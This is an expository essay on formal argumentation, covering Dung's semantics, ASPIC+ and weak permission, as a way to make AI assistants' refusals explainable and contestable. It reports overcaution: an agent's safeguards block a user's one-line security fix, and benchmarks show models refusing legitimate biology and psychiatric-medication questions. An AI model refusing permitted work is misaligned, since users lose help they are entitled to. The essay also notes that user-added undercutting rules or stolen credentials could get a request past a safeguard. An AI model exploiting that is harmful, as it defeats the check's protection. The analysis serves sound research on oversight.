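# Formal argumentation as a basis for AI safety decisions that can be contested

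## Arguments, attacks and what it means to contest a decision

Formal argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to draw conclusions from conflicting arguments. It represents a dispute as an argument graph, in which each node is an argument and each arrow is an attack by one argument on another. Some versions add a second kind of arrow for support. A fixed rule determines from the arrows which arguments are accepted. The standard form of the theory dates from 1995, and it was first used to reason from incomplete or contradictory information. More recently, some researchers have proposed it as a format for AI systems' decisions. An assistant that granted or refused a request would set out the reasons for and against as a graph, which people could inspect and correct. The researchers hope this would make such decisions easier to oversee and contest, and more consistent.

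techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a software engineer, records the sort of decision at issue. The engineer had asked Claude Code, a programming agent from the company Anthropic, to look for easy security improvements in a product he was working on. It found an oversight that a one-line change would repair. He went along with the fix, and then the model's safeguards stopped the work. He could apply for an exemption, but on his account that meant waiting several business days, handing over an identity document, giving up any special terms on data retention, and perhaps hearing no at the end.

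This is one angry user's account, but mistaken refusals are common. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested a range of models on biology questions, including prompts written as legitimate research requests. The models refused 20% of these requests (845 of 4,226), and three models refused more than half. Some refusals come with no reason. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test on mental health conversations, Claude Opus 5 returned an empty refusal in 10 of 610 cases, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests written as if by a clinician about a patient's care.

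To dispute the refusal, the engineer would first need to know the reason for it. Suppose the reason was that anyone asking about a security flaw might be an attacker. He would then need a way to answer that he runs the service. He would also need a rule that determines when an answer counts, or the assistant could politely acknowledge his point and refuse again. If his answer did count, the decision would have to change.

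### Which arguments stand

Formal argumentation supplies the rule. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out to give a mathematical account of the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. (Nonmonotonic reasoning is reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion.) His argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation that lists which argument attacks which. It does not represent what the arguments are about or how they work inside.

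A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set S defends an argument A if, for every argument that attacks A, some member of S attacks that attacker. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible, meaning a person could hold that position without contradiction and without leaving any objection unanswered.

Dung then defines the characteristic function F, which takes a set of arguments and returns everything the set defends:

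F(S) = {A : S defends A}

Adding arguments to a set S never removes any from F(S), the set of arguments that S defends. So if we start from the empty set and apply F repeatedly, the result can only grow. On a finite graph it eventually stops growing, and the final set is the grounded extension, the smallest set S for which F(S) = S.

The engineer's case can illustrate the calculation. His post also says he wants to know whether publicly available attack code would work against his own services, and the model will not help with that either. The five arguments below are an invented reconstruction of both disputes.

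- a: Make the fix, because the user owns the product and asked for it.
- b: Nobody has shown that the user owns the product; an attacker would claim the same.
- c: The user is working with the administrator's credentials for the live service.
- d: Write a test attack, because the owner has to know whether the published code works on his service.
- e: Do not write a test attack, because the same code would work against other companies.

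Argument b attacks both a and d, since both depend on the user being the owner. Argument c attacks b. Arguments d and e attack each other.

Before the engineer replies, the graph does not contain c. Nothing attacks b, so the empty set defends it, and F(∅) = {b}. Since b attacks d, the only attacker of e, the set {b} also defends e, and F({b}) = {b, e}. Applying F again adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {b, e}, and the assistant has a formally correct case for refusing both requests.

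With c in the graph, only c has no attacker, so F(∅) = {c}. The only attacker of a is b, which c attacks, so F({c}) = {a, c}. Applying F again gives {a, c}, so the calculation stops.

| Argument | Status without c | Status with c |
|---|---|---|
| a: make the fix | rejected | accepted |
| b: ownership is unproven | accepted | rejected |
| c: he has the credentials | absent | accepted |
| d: write a test attack | rejected | undecided |
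| e: do not write one | accepted | undecided |

Argument a is accepted again because its only attacker has been defeated, which is called reinstatement. The credentials answer one objection to the test attack but not the other, and the only argument that attacks e is d itself. The grounded extension is built up from arguments that nothing attacks, so it never admits an argument that only defends itself. Arguments d and e therefore stay undecided, meaning that the grounded extension neither contains nor attacks them. In Dung's own example of such a standoff, the grounded extension is empty because the only two arguments attack each other. One says that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the other that he was not because he was a Republican.

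An assistant still has to respond to the test attack, but the mathematics doesn't determine how. Its designers must choose whether it allows an undecided request, refuses it, or passes it to a person.

### Less cautious answers

A semantics is a rule for computing acceptance from a graph. Dung introduced four, of which grounded semantics is the most cautious. A complete extension is a conflict-free set that contains exactly the arguments it defends, and the grounded extension is always the smallest complete extension. The engineer's graph has three complete extensions, {a, c}, {a, c, d} and {a, c, e}, so {a, c} is the grounded one. Preferred extensions are admissible sets not contained in any larger admissible set. This graph has two, {a, c, d} and {a, c, e}, one for each way of settling the standoff. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it, and here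 the stable extensions are the same two sets.

Stable and preferred extensions can differ when three arguments attack one another in a ring, a case that Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin work through in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*. The ring has no stable extension, and its only preferred extension is the empty set. This is a problem for anyone who wants every question settled, because adding such a ring to the engineer's graph, even on an unrelated matter, leaves the whole graph without a stable extension, although a and c remain in the grounded extension.

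The choice between these rules matters in practice. Under preferred semantics, an assistant could adopt {a, c, d}, write the test attack, and justify it with an admissible set of arguments. The grounded extension does not permit this, which makes it attractive where a wrong permission is dangerous. But it can easily leave a question undecided. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, a retrospective published 25 years after Dung's paper under the same title, gives a medical example. Guidelines favour one drug, and a recent trial favours another. Some experts consider the trial's evidence sufficient, while others consider it too thin. The two recommendations attack each other, as do the two opinions of the trial, and the criticism of the trial also attacks the case for the second drug. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension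 is empty and gives a doctor no guidance. There are three stable extensions, but they do not all support the same drug. Many real disputes have this structure, which is one reason later formalisms add priorities to break ties.

The framework has a more basic limit, which its own specialists stress. Baroni and colleagues divide argument-based reasoning into three stages: building the arguments and attacks from some body of knowledge, finding the acceptable arguments, and drawing the conclusions. Dung's theory covers only the second stage, and they warn against treating it as a complete account of arguing. In the engineer's case, the error arose in the first stage. Argument c was missing, so the calculation correctly derived a refusal that c shows to be wrong. No semantics can detect a missing argument or an attack that should not be there. Argument graphs can therefore help with mistaken decisions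 only if the people affected can change the graphs.

### What contesting a decision requires

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Imperial College London, divides contestability into parts. The system being challenged has a model that turns inputs into decisions, an explanation method, and a redress method that corrects the problem when a challenge succeeds. The challenger, who may be a person or another AI system, brings grounds for the challenge. Both sides also need a way to interact, such as ordinary conversation or a formal protocol between machines.

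Their example is a bank whose lending model consists of three rules. The first counts applicants as continuously employed if they have a job and have taken no career breaks. The second grants the loan to continuously employed applicants, and the third denies it to everyone else. The model turns down a woman who has a job but has taken parental leave. She could contest three things.

The first target is the output. She can object to the refusal whatever the reason for it, and she does not strictly need an explanation to do so. The second is the reasoning behind this output, such as the way the rules treat her leave as a break in employment. The third is the model as a whole. A bank manager or a regulator might challenge it without any single applicant in mind, on the ground that its definition of continuous employment is biased. Correcting one decision is called local contestation, and correcting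 the reasoning shared by many decisions is called global contestation.

The kind of explanation matters a good deal for the second and third targets. Many standard methods identify the input features that weighed most in a decision. The applicant would learn from such a method that her career break counted against her. She would learn more from the rules themselves, because they would show that the bank makes no distinction between parental leave and any other gap, which she could then attack. Leofante and colleagues also want explanations to be faithful, meaning that they state what actually produced the decision. If an explanation were unfaithful, she could refute it completely and leave the real basis of the decision untouched.

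In the example, redress means rewriting the first rule so that breaks for training or parental leave no longer count. One applicant's complaint then changes the outcome for everyone in her position.

The engineer had much less than this. He had grounds for a challenge and knew that a safeguard had stopped the work, but the exemption he describes would approve him as a user, not reconsider the refusal. In the graph above, adding c challenges the reasoning behind one output, and recomputing the grounded extension is the redress. A challenge to the whole model would target the general policy of treating an unverified owner as a possible attacker.

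Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability more narrowly. They count only information that the person affected can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, where revoking includes review and correction. They distinguish evidence good enough to trigger a review from evidence good enough to overturn the decision, and their definition requires only the first. The engineer's graph contains a counterpart of each, since c overturns the objection to the fix but only unsettles the objection to the test attack. They also point out that the relationship between the person affected and the institution that made the decision is adversarial, because the institution may prefer that nobody find the error and can choose its explanations accordingly.

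Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, contrast contesting a decision with recourse. Recourse treats the decision as correct and advises the person on what to change, such as paying off a debt before reapplying. Contesting starts from the possibility that the decision is wrong. With an AI assistant, recourse would mean rewording a request until it gets through, which would help attackers at least as much as owners. Freiesleben, Meding and König prove that several popular explanation methods, even combined with sound human intuitions, can show only that the model errs somewhere near the case in question. To overturn the decision itself, a person needs stronger evidence. This can be a disagreement between models that the data support equally well, proof that the system had a fact wrong, or evidence that the system left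 out and that outweighs what it had, as when a student accused of cheating produces her drafts. Argument c is of this third kind.

### A position and the case against it

Leofante and colleagues also argue that computational argumentation is "ideally suited" to support every part of contestability. Argument graphs can explain a decision, for instance by showing the tree of attacks and replies that led to it. Research on how graphs change when someone adds or removes an argument provides methods of redress. Formal dialogues between agents provide the interaction, and the challenger's grounds can be added as arguments of the same type as the system's own. Leofante and colleagues cite existing work for each part, but acknowledge that nobody had yet combined the parts into a working system, that their claim still needed evidence from future work, and that other techniques, such as formal verification,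 could serve some of the same purposes.

Two years later, the thesis was still largely unproven. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) cites the position paper as one of two works indicating that argumentation is particularly suitable, but a position paper is not strong enough evidence for that claim. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) is also a position paper. It argues for argumentation as a basis for systems that lay out the evidence for and against competing hypotheses and leave the choice to a person.

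The most practical objection is the amount of labour involved. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that Algocate, an earlier system that lets people contest decisions by appeal to norms, needs a complete logical specification of the norms and a ranking of arguments by strength, and institutions seldom have either. The same difficulty long held back argument graphs. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, think that large language models remove it. In their design, a language model writes the arguments and attacks, each with a pointer to its source text. A separate program computes which arguments stand, and recomputes everything when a user edits the graph. A physician who sees a recommendation to prescribe a drug could add that the patient has a contraindication, and the recommendation might change. This answers the objection about labour, but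 the language model can make mistakes when it writes the arguments and attacks, and no semantics can check that stage.

### Three claims that could turn out false

Vasileiou and colleagues list open questions about such systems, including whether inspecting and correcting arguments takes longer than doing the work alone, and how easily people can find a mistake. These questions make it possible to test the general hope for such systems. Each test needs a baseline, and the fairest is an easy-to-build assistant that gives its reasons in ordinary prose and lets the user challenge them.

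The claim about oversight is that reviewers given the graph catch more wrong decisions than reviewers given a prose explanation of the same decisions, without spending much more time. The claim is false if both groups do equally well. If the graph's apparent rigour leads reviewers to approve bad decisions, it makes oversight worse. The claim also fails if the graph is unfaithful, because reviewers are then checking reasons that played no part in the decision.

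Contestability is harder to measure, because counting reversed mistakes would give a perfect score to an assistant that gave in to every objection. Graphs have to help people with good grounds get a wrong decision changed, while people with bad grounds still fail. The claim that graphs help is wrong if users cannot find the argument they disagree with, if a plain complaint in prose works as well, or if somebody with stolen credentials can enter argument c and get whatever he asks for.

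Consistency still has to be tested, even though the same graph always has the same grounded extension, because a language model must first turn each request into a graph. If it includes b one time and leaves it out the next, the same question will get two different answers even though the calculation is exact. The claim that graphs make decisions more consistent holds only if both of two conditions are met. Requests that differ only in wording or irrelevant detail must end in the same decision more often with graphs than without them, and a user's correction in one case must carry over to the other cases it should govern.

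## Writing a refusal as rules and counterarguments in ASPIC+

Dung's theory starts from a finished list of arguments and attacks, and ASPIC+ provides a way to produce that list. A designer writes down premises and rules, and its definitions determine which arguments exist, which ones attack each other and which attacks succeed. Modgil and Prakken (2018), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, describe ASPIC+ as a framework for specifying systems, not a system in itself, because its users must supply the language, rules and priorities. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) uses it to reason about moral choices.

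### From rules to a graph

An ASPIC+ theory contains premises and rules. Some premises, called axioms, cannot be challenged, while ordinary premises can. A strict rule, written with →, has no exceptions, so anyone who accepts its conditions must accept its conclusion. A defeasible rule, written with ⇒, normally holds, but a good enough reason can override it. Defeasible rules can also be named, so that an argument's conclusion can be about the rule itself, for instance that it does not apply in this case.

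Take a health assistant and a user who says she is a nurse. She asks which dose of paracetamol is dangerous. A nurse may need to know this for her work, and so may somebody who is planning an overdose. The theory has two certain premises, that she asks this question and that she says she is a nurse. It has three defeasible rules:

- d1: she asks for a dangerous dose ⇒ do not answer
- d2: she says she is a nurse ⇒ she is a nurse
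- d3: she is a nurse ⇒ answer

The priorities are d2 < d1 < d3. A nurse's need for the information (d3) outweighs the general ban (d1), and the rule of taking people at their word (d2) ranks lowest.

A premise on its own counts as an argument. Applying a rule to the conclusions of existing arguments produces a larger argument, which keeps the smaller ones as its sub-arguments. Besides the two bare premises, this theory yields three arguments:

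- R applies d1 to her question and concludes that the assistant should not answer.
- N applies d2 to her statement and concludes that she is a nurse.
- A applies d3 to the conclusion of N and concludes that the assistant should answer.

One argument can attack another in three ways. Undermining contradicts an ordinary premise. Rebutting contradicts the conclusion of a defeasible rule. Undercutting concludes that a defeasible rule does not apply. An attack on a sub-argument also attacks every argument that contains it, so anything that attacks N also attacks A.

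In ASPIC+, an argument attacks another only through its own final conclusion. Modgil and Prakken give the example of Tweety the penguin. "Penguins don't fly, so Tweety doesn't fly" attacks the argument that Tweety flies because birds do. Someone could extend the attacking argument by adding that animals which don't fly have no wings. The longer argument concludes that Tweety has no wings, so it does not attack the claim that Tweety flies. Nobody would offer it as a reply when the shorter one is available, and counting every such extension would greatly increase the number of attacks.

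Premises marked as certain and steps that use strict rules cannot be attacked. If the designer made d1 a strict rule, R would contain nothing that the user could attack, and it would defeat A whatever she said. The designer can use this to write a ban that no claim can lift, but then nobody can contest the ban within the graph.

In the nurse's case R and A rebut each other. Priorities decide which of these attacks succeeds, and the name for a successful attack is a defeat. If X attacks Y at a sub-argument Y′, then:

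X defeats Y if the attack is an undercut, or if X is not weaker than Y′

The comparison is only with the part of Y under attack. ASPIC+ also allows one-way conflicts, which, like undercuts, succeed regardless of priority. They suit assumptions that hold only for lack of contrary evidence, such as "nothing suggests that this user is a child". Any accepted evidence that the user is a child should displace that assumption, whatever its priority.

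The arguments and defeats together form an ordinary Dung graph, so the calculation of the grounded extension works as before.

An assistant with many users would need general rules, such as "whoever says she is a nurse is one". Diller, Gaggl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grounding Rule-Based Argumentation Using Datalog* that most existing software for ASPIC+ cannot handle rules with variables. A program must first write out a copy of each rule for each combination of individuals, and the number of copies can grow exponentially. Their prototype leaves out copies that don't affect the result. They also note a shortage of test cases from real problems, which makes it hard to judge how such software would handle an assistant's full set of policies.

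### Two ways to compare arguments

The designer ranked rules, but defeat depends on comparing arguments, which may each contain several rules. Modgil and Prakken give two principles for deriving a ranking of arguments from the ranking of rules. The last-link principle compares only the last defeasible rules in each argument, or their ordinary premises if neither argument has a defeasible rule. The weakest-link principle compares all the defeasible rules and all the ordinary premises, so one weak rule or premise can cause an argument to be defeated.

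Last link compares the last rule in R, d1, with the last rule in A, d3. Since d1 < d3, R is weaker than A, so R's attack fails and A's succeeds. The grounded extension contains N and A, along with the two certain premises, so the nurse gets her answer.

The weakest-link principle leads to a refusal. Both arguments use only premises that are certain, so the comparison depends only on their rules, which are {d1} for R and {d2, d3} for A. The weakest of these rules is d2, which makes A the weaker argument. R therefore defeats A, and the grounded extension contains N and R.

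The refusal also depends on how weakest link compares sets. There are two options for saying that a set Γ ranks below a set Γ′:

- Elitist: some member of Γ is lower than every member of Γ′.
- Democratic: every member of Γ is lower than some member of Γ′.

Under both comparisons, an empty set never ranks below another set, and every non-empty set ranks below it, because an argument without defeasible rules has none that could fail. The refusal above used the elitist comparison, under which d2 alone is enough to make A weaker. Under the democratic comparison, A would be weaker only if d2 and d3 both ranked below d1, and d3 does not. R is weaker instead, because d1 ranks below d3, so the assistant answers.

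Most specialists consider last link more reasonable for reasoning about norms, according to *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024). The nurse's case fits that advice only partly, because rules d1 and d3 are norms about what the assistant should do, while d2 is a rule of thumb about whom to believe. Last link leaves d2 out of the comparison, so anyone who types "I am a nurse" gets the answer, however low the designer ranks d2.

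Weakest link takes the doubt about d2 into account, but the result is odd. The assistant accepts that she is a nurse, since nothing attacks N, and its rule that nurses get answers outranks the ban, yet it still refuses her. If the designer's worry is that she may be lying, the theory ought to contain an argument against N.

Elitist weakest link also fails to rank conflicting arguments that share their weakest rule. Suppose a rule d5, ranked above d3, sends nurses to the hospital pharmacist instead of answering them. The arguments from d3 and d5 both rest on d2, the weakest rule in each, so neither argument counts as weaker, even though d5 outranks d3. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (2017) uses a version of weakest link that leaves out the rules two arguments share, which would settle the conflict in favour of d5.

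### A rule that switches off another rule

Keep last link, under which the assistant answers, and suppose that the user's message sounds desperate. Screening software adds an ordinary premise D, that the message shows distress. The designer has foreseen this with a fourth rule:

- d4: the message shows distress ⇒ d2 does not apply

Applying d4 to D produces an argument U, which undercuts N. Since N is part of A, U defeats A as well. A was the only argument that defeated R, so R is reinstated. The grounded extension now contains D, U and R, and the assistant refuses.

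In U, the user's distress removes the reason to believe her claim that she is a nurse, but it does not show that the claim is false. Modgil and Prakken explain this kind of attack with a standard example from the philosopher John Pollock. An object that looks red is normally red, but if a red light is shining on it, its appearance is no longer a reason to think it is red, though it may still be.

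Rule d4 is not in the ranking and does not need to be. Modgil and Prakken argue that an undercut already expresses a preference for not drawing the conclusion, so a ranking that favoured the rule under attack would contradict it. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* disputes this for legal reasoning, where it treats an undercut as equivalent to an opposing norm that rests on a higher-ranking principle, so somebody has to justify the higher rank.

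The objection carries some weight for an AI system that people can contest. If users may add their own rules, one of them could add "the question is hypothetical ⇒ d1 does not apply". The resulting argument would defeat R however high d1 ranks, and the assistant would answer anyone who claims to be a nurse. The assistant could still attack the premise that the question is hypothetical, and priorities would matter there. But d1's rank alone gives no protection, so a designer who relies on priorities for safety has to control who can add undercutting rules.

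### The user contests the refusal

Suppose the user replies that the distressed words are not hers. She was quoting a patient. Her reply enters the theory as an ordinary premise Q, that the words are a quotation, and a strict rule:

- s1: the words are a quotation → the message does not show distress

By distress the theory here means the user's own. Applying s1 to Q gives an argument Q⁺, which undermines D. The theory also needs the reverse of s1:

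- s2: the message shows distress → the words are not a quotation

Applying s2 to D gives an argument D⁺, which undermines Q. Neither argument uses a defeasible rule, so the last-link principle compares their two ordinary premises, and the outcome depends on how they rank.

| Ranking of the premises | Message shows distress (D) | Answer (A) | Do not answer (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| quotation above distress | rejected | accepted | rejected |
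| no priority | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| distress above quotation | accepted | rejected | accepted |

If the quotation is ranked higher, Q⁺ defeats D and every argument built on it, including U, so N and A are reinstated. Without a priority, D and Q defeat each other, which leaves U undecided, and in turn N, A and R. The grounded extension then contains only the two certain premises, and whether the assistant may answer depends on how its designers treat an undecided result.

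The strict rule s1 is hard to defend as a description of people, because people in despair may well quote songs that express how they feel. It would be more accurate to use a defeasible rule that quoted words normally don't show the writer's own distress. But under last link her reply would then always fail, because it would contain a defeasible rule while D, a bare premise, contains none, and a non-empty set ranks below the empty set whatever the priorities are. Under weakest link, she could reach a standoff with a favourable ranking, but she could never win, because an argument without defeasible rules can never be weaker than one that has them.

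A designer could avoid this problem by treating the distress as a conclusion. The certain premise would be that the software flagged the message, and a defeasible rule would lead from the flag to distress. The user could then undercut that rule on the ground that the flagged words are a quotation. Her undercut would succeed without any priority, and the assistant would have to show that the words are her own. An honest nurse could win under this version, which she could not under the first, but so could a liar unless the assistant can refute the lie. Because the outcome can change while the facts stay the same, an auditor has to check the form of the rules as well as their content.

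### What an overseer can learn, and who sets the priorities

An overseer who sees only "I can't help with that" cannot tell whether the assistant refused under weakest link or because of distress. The graphs show the reason, which determines how a reviewer can correct the refusal. Under weakest link, the assistant accepts that the user is a nurse but refuses because it ranks d2 low, so a reviewer who disagrees has to change the priorities or the method of comparison. After the distress flag, the refusal depends on an ordinary premise that may be false, and a reviewer can check it against the message.

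The graph also shows a gap in the policy that no number of refusals to unverified users would reveal. Rule d4 attacks d2, the step from "she says she is a nurse" to "she is a nurse". If the user had logged in with a hospital account, her profession could be a certain premise, and the assistant would not need d2. Her distress would then make no difference, and the assistant would tell a verified nurse in crisis which dose is dangerous. The designer may have intended this, or may have overlooked that nurses can be suicidal too. If distress should count against everyone, it has to undercut d3 as well.

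Someone has to set the priorities in the example, which means ranking the rules, ranking the premises and choosing between last link and weakest link. Weakest link also requires a choice between the elitist and democratic comparisons. ASPIC+ does not specify where a ranking comes from. Modgil suggests basing it on the certainty of premises and rules or the reliability of their sources, in the tutorial slides *The ASPIC+ Framework for Structured Argumentation*. For an assistant, the developer would presumably choose, subject to legal requirements. Language models could draft the rules and the ranking, but how well they do so would need to be tested.

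Letting one party set all the priorities would defeat the purpose of contesting a decision. A user would rank her own premise first, and a developer who ranked distress above quotation in advance would have decided the nurse's challenge before she made it. A more promising arrangement is for the developer to rank the general rules and for a reviewer to rank the disputed premises, using evidence such as quotation marks or the patient's name in the message. Modgil and Prakken also mention earlier work in which priorities are conclusions of arguments, so people can dispute them like any other conclusion.

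The user may not know the ranking. In *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks*, Yuste-Ginel (2026) studies ASPIC+ theories with uncertain preferences. On one of his interpretations, the uncertainty is that an agent does not know how another agent ranks the arguments. In one of his examples, two defeasible rules lead to opposite conclusions and their ranking is unknown. The first argument may defeat the second, the second may defeat the first, or each may defeat the other, so three graphs are possible. A nurse who cannot see how the assistant ranks distress and quotation faces the same three possibilities, and doesn't know whether it is worth replying. Publishing the ranking would help her, but it would also help a liar choose which story to use.

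### Conclusions that contradict each other

Overseers also need some assurance that the accepted conclusions make sense together. Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, showed that several rule-based systems failed in this respect, and proposed tests that they called rationality postulates. The postulates apply to the conclusions of the arguments in an extension:

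- Closure: if the conclusions include all the conditions of a strict rule, they also include its conclusion.
- Direct consistency: the conclusions never include both a statement and its negation.
- Indirect consistency: no contradiction appears even after applying every strict rule to the conclusions.

In their best-known example, a man called John wears what looks like a wedding ring, which is a defeasible reason to think he is married. He also often goes out late with his friends, which is a defeasible reason to think he is a bachelor. Under two strict rules, a married man has a wife and a bachelor does not.

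The failure depends on how rebuttal is defined. ASPIC+ uses restricted rebuttal, in which an argument can rebut only the conclusion of a defeasible rule. "John has a wife" and "John has no wife" both come from strict rules, so neither can be rebutted. The graph therefore contains no attacks, and the system accepts both statements, which violates direct consistency.

Unrestricted rebuttal also allows attacks on the conclusion of a strict rule, provided that the attacked argument contains a defeasible step. The arguments that John has a wife and that he does not now attack each other, and the grounded extension leaves both undecided. But nothing attacks the arguments that he is married and that he is a bachelor, so the system accepts both. This breaks closure, since the system accepts that he is married but not that he has a wife. The accepted conclusions are directly consistent, because "married"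 and "bachelor" are not formal negations of each other, but applying the strict rules to them yields the contradiction that he both has and does not have a wife.

The remedy is to add the reverse of each strict rule. If John has no wife, he is not married, and if he has a wife, he is not a bachelor. The argument that he has a wife can then be extended to conclude that he is not a bachelor, which directly rebuts the defeasible step that concludes he is. Likewise, the argument that he has no wife can be extended to conclude that he is not married. Both claims are undecided unless one of the defeasible rules has priority. A set of strict rules that contains all these reversals is closed under transposition. When a rule has several conditions, each reversal replaces one condition with the negated conclusion, keeps the others, and concludes the negation of the condition it replaced.

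This is why the nurse's theory needed s2. If the designer left it out and ranked distress above quotation, Q⁺ would be too weak to defeat D, and D could not attack Q⁺ because Q⁺ ends in a strict rule. The grounded extension would contain both, so the assistant would accept both that the message shows distress and that it does not. It would still refuse, but every other rule that depends on the user not being in distress could use the false conclusion. Without s2 and without a ranking, the assistant would make the opposite error, because her reply would win automatically.

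Modgil and Prakken prove that ASPIC+ satisfies all three postulates under grounded, preferred and stable semantics if the theory meets certain conditions:

1. The strict rules are closed under transposition, or under a similar property called contraposition.
2. The certain premises do not contradict each other, even after applying the strict rules.
3. One-way conflicts never target a certain premise or the conclusion of a strict rule.
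4. The ranking of arguments is reasonable. An argument with no uncertain parts ranks above every argument that has some, and adding strict steps or certain premises does not change an argument's rank. Nor can each argument in a group outrank an argument built by strict steps from all the others.

Last link and weakest link both satisfy the fourth condition, with either way of comparing sets. Modgil and Prakken also prove that if an extension contains an argument, it contains all of that argument's sub-arguments, so no accepted decision depends on a rejected step.

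These guarantees assume that the graph contains every argument the theory can produce. Modgil and Prakken discuss a case that other researchers had raised as an objection to priorities. An expert argues that a violin is a Stradivarius and therefore expensive, and a three-year-old says that it isn't a Stradivarius. The expert is more reliable, so the child's attack fails. If the graph contains only these two arguments, nothing attacks the child's claim, and the system accepts both. The full theory also produces the expert's sub-argument that the violin is a Stradivarius, which defeats the child's claim. A program that generates arguments from rules will include this sub-argument automatically, but a person or a language model writing arguments one by one could easily leave it out.

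A designer cannot use the postulates to determine which decision is right, because the answer under last link and the refusal under weakest link both satisfy all of them.

### Other ways of keeping the conclusions consistent

Restricted rebuttal can seem unnatural in conversation, because a person who disagrees with a conclusion has to attack some earlier step. Experiments have examined which form of rebuttal people prefer. ASPIC−, a variant with unrestricted rebuttal, avoids this problem but has weaker guarantees. It meets the three postulates only under grounded semantics, and only if the strict rules are closed under transposition and the designer ranks one rule above the other, or declares them equal, for every pair of defeasible rules.

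Cramer and Friese (2026) take a different approach in *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* and add two postulates about combining unrelated theories. Non-interference requires that neither theory change the conclusions of the other. Crash-resistance rules out the extreme case, in which one theory makes every unrelated theory irrelevant. An assistant with policies on many subjects needs both. If its strict rules include classical logic, in which anything follows from a contradiction, a conflict between "answer" and "do not answer" about paracetamol can generate an argument against a conclusion about computer security.

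One earlier system meets all five postulates, but only under grounded semantics and without undercuts, and the nurse's theory needs undercuts for d4. Cramer and Friese know of no system that meets all five under a less cautious semantics, such as preferred, allows undercuts and priorities, and avoids the drawbacks of restricted rebuttal. They also found an error in the proof for an earlier system that Cramer designed with another colleague. The proof did not cover strict rules without conditions.

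Deductive ASPIC⊖ adds a second kind of arrow to the graph, which runs from the conditions of a strict rule to its conclusion. If all the conditions are accepted, the conclusion must be accepted too. If the conclusion is rejected, at least one of the conditions must also be rejected, but never one that is stronger than the rest. The system also lets an argument attack several conclusions jointly, on the ground that they cannot all be true.

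One of Cramer and Friese's examples has three statements that cannot all be true. The first is certain, and the other two come from defeasible rules of equal rank. ASPIC+ would use a reversed strict rule to carry the conflict back to the weaker steps. Their system does this by rejecting the combination of the three statements. Each of the two preferred extensions keeps the certain statement and drops one of the others. Cramer and Friese prove that their system satisfies all five postulates under a version of preferred semantics, with undercuts, priorities and a more liberal form of rebuttal than ASPIC+ uses.

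The proof assumes that the designer has ranked every pair of defeasible rules or declared them equal, which is a demanding assumption when the rules come from different departments or laws. It also uses elitist weakest link, the comparison that leads to refusing the nurse. Switching to last link may not be simple, since Cramer and Friese cite a case in which closure fails when another system, which deletes inconsistent arguments, uses last link.

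## What is proved about permission when rules conflict

Rules that come from different departments or laws often conflict without any ranking between them. Suppose a company tells its assistant to help unless help is forbidden, and a manager asks for the personnel file of someone on her team. One rule requires the assistant to give managers these files. Another forbids it to release a file while the employee has a complaint open against the manager, and this employee has one. Neither rule has priority. Whether the assistant may help then depends on whether "forbidden" covers cases where the argument for a prohibition neither wins nor loses.

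### Two kinds of permission

An act is strongly permitted if a rule allows it, often as an exception to a prohibition. It is weakly permitted if no prohibition can be derived. In *Deontic Argumentation*, a paper on reasoning about obligations and permissions, Governatori and Rotolo (2025) point out that criminal law relies heavily on weak permission. Under the maxim *nullum crimen sine lege*, whatever the criminal law does not prohibit is permitted. In their example, an Italian public officer signs a forged document. Doing so knowingly is a crime. If he does not know about the forgery, the prohibition does not cover his act, so it is weakly permitted, although no rule allows officers to sign forgeries unknowingly.

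An assistant told to help unless help is forbidden needs only weak permission. If it needed strong permission, it would refuse every request its designers had not foreseen. But in the formal systems discussed below, an argument for a weak permission attacks nothing, while an argument for a strong permission attacks any argument for the opposite obligation. Only a strong permission can therefore compete with a prohibition the company adds later.

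The wording of a policy should show whether a permission is strong or weak. Governatori and Rotolo suggest that "authorised" indicates strong permission and "provided that it is not forbidden" indicates weak permission. When a legal provision makes permission a condition for something else, they read "permission" as covering both kinds.

### A ship with two conflicting duties

Governatori (2024), in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, proved that two standard semantics fail to derive weak permission from an unresolved conflict between obligations. His example is a real dispute from 2019, when the Italian government banned the Sea-Watch 3, a ship run by a non-governmental organisation, from rescuing migrants in Italy's contiguous zone, a belt of the Mediterranean beyond the country's territorial waters. But maritime law obliges a ship to assist a nearby vessel in distress.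 As Governatori presents the law, a ship that is permitted not to assist must alert the authorities and keep clear of the area.

Suppose the crew finds a migrant boat in distress in this zone, alerts the authorities and stays. Whether staying breaks the rules depends on whether the ship was permitted not to assist.

If we take the facts as given, the conflict produces six arguments. Two are for the conflicting obligations, and two are for the strong permissions that follow from them, since whatever is obligatory is permitted. The last two are for weak permissions. Governatori's system includes a weak permission for every act by default, and only an argument for the opposite obligation can attack it.

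| Argument | Conclusion | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| O⁺ | the ship must assist | O⁻, P⁻ |
| O⁻ | the ship must not assist | O⁺, P⁺ |
| P⁺ | it is strongly permitted to assist | O⁻, P⁻ |
| P⁻ | it is strongly permitted not to assist | O⁺, P⁺ |
| W⁺ | it is weakly permitted to assist | O⁻ |
| W⁻ | it is weakly permitted not to assist | O⁺ |

Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. It contains neither duty, but it contains neither weak permission either.

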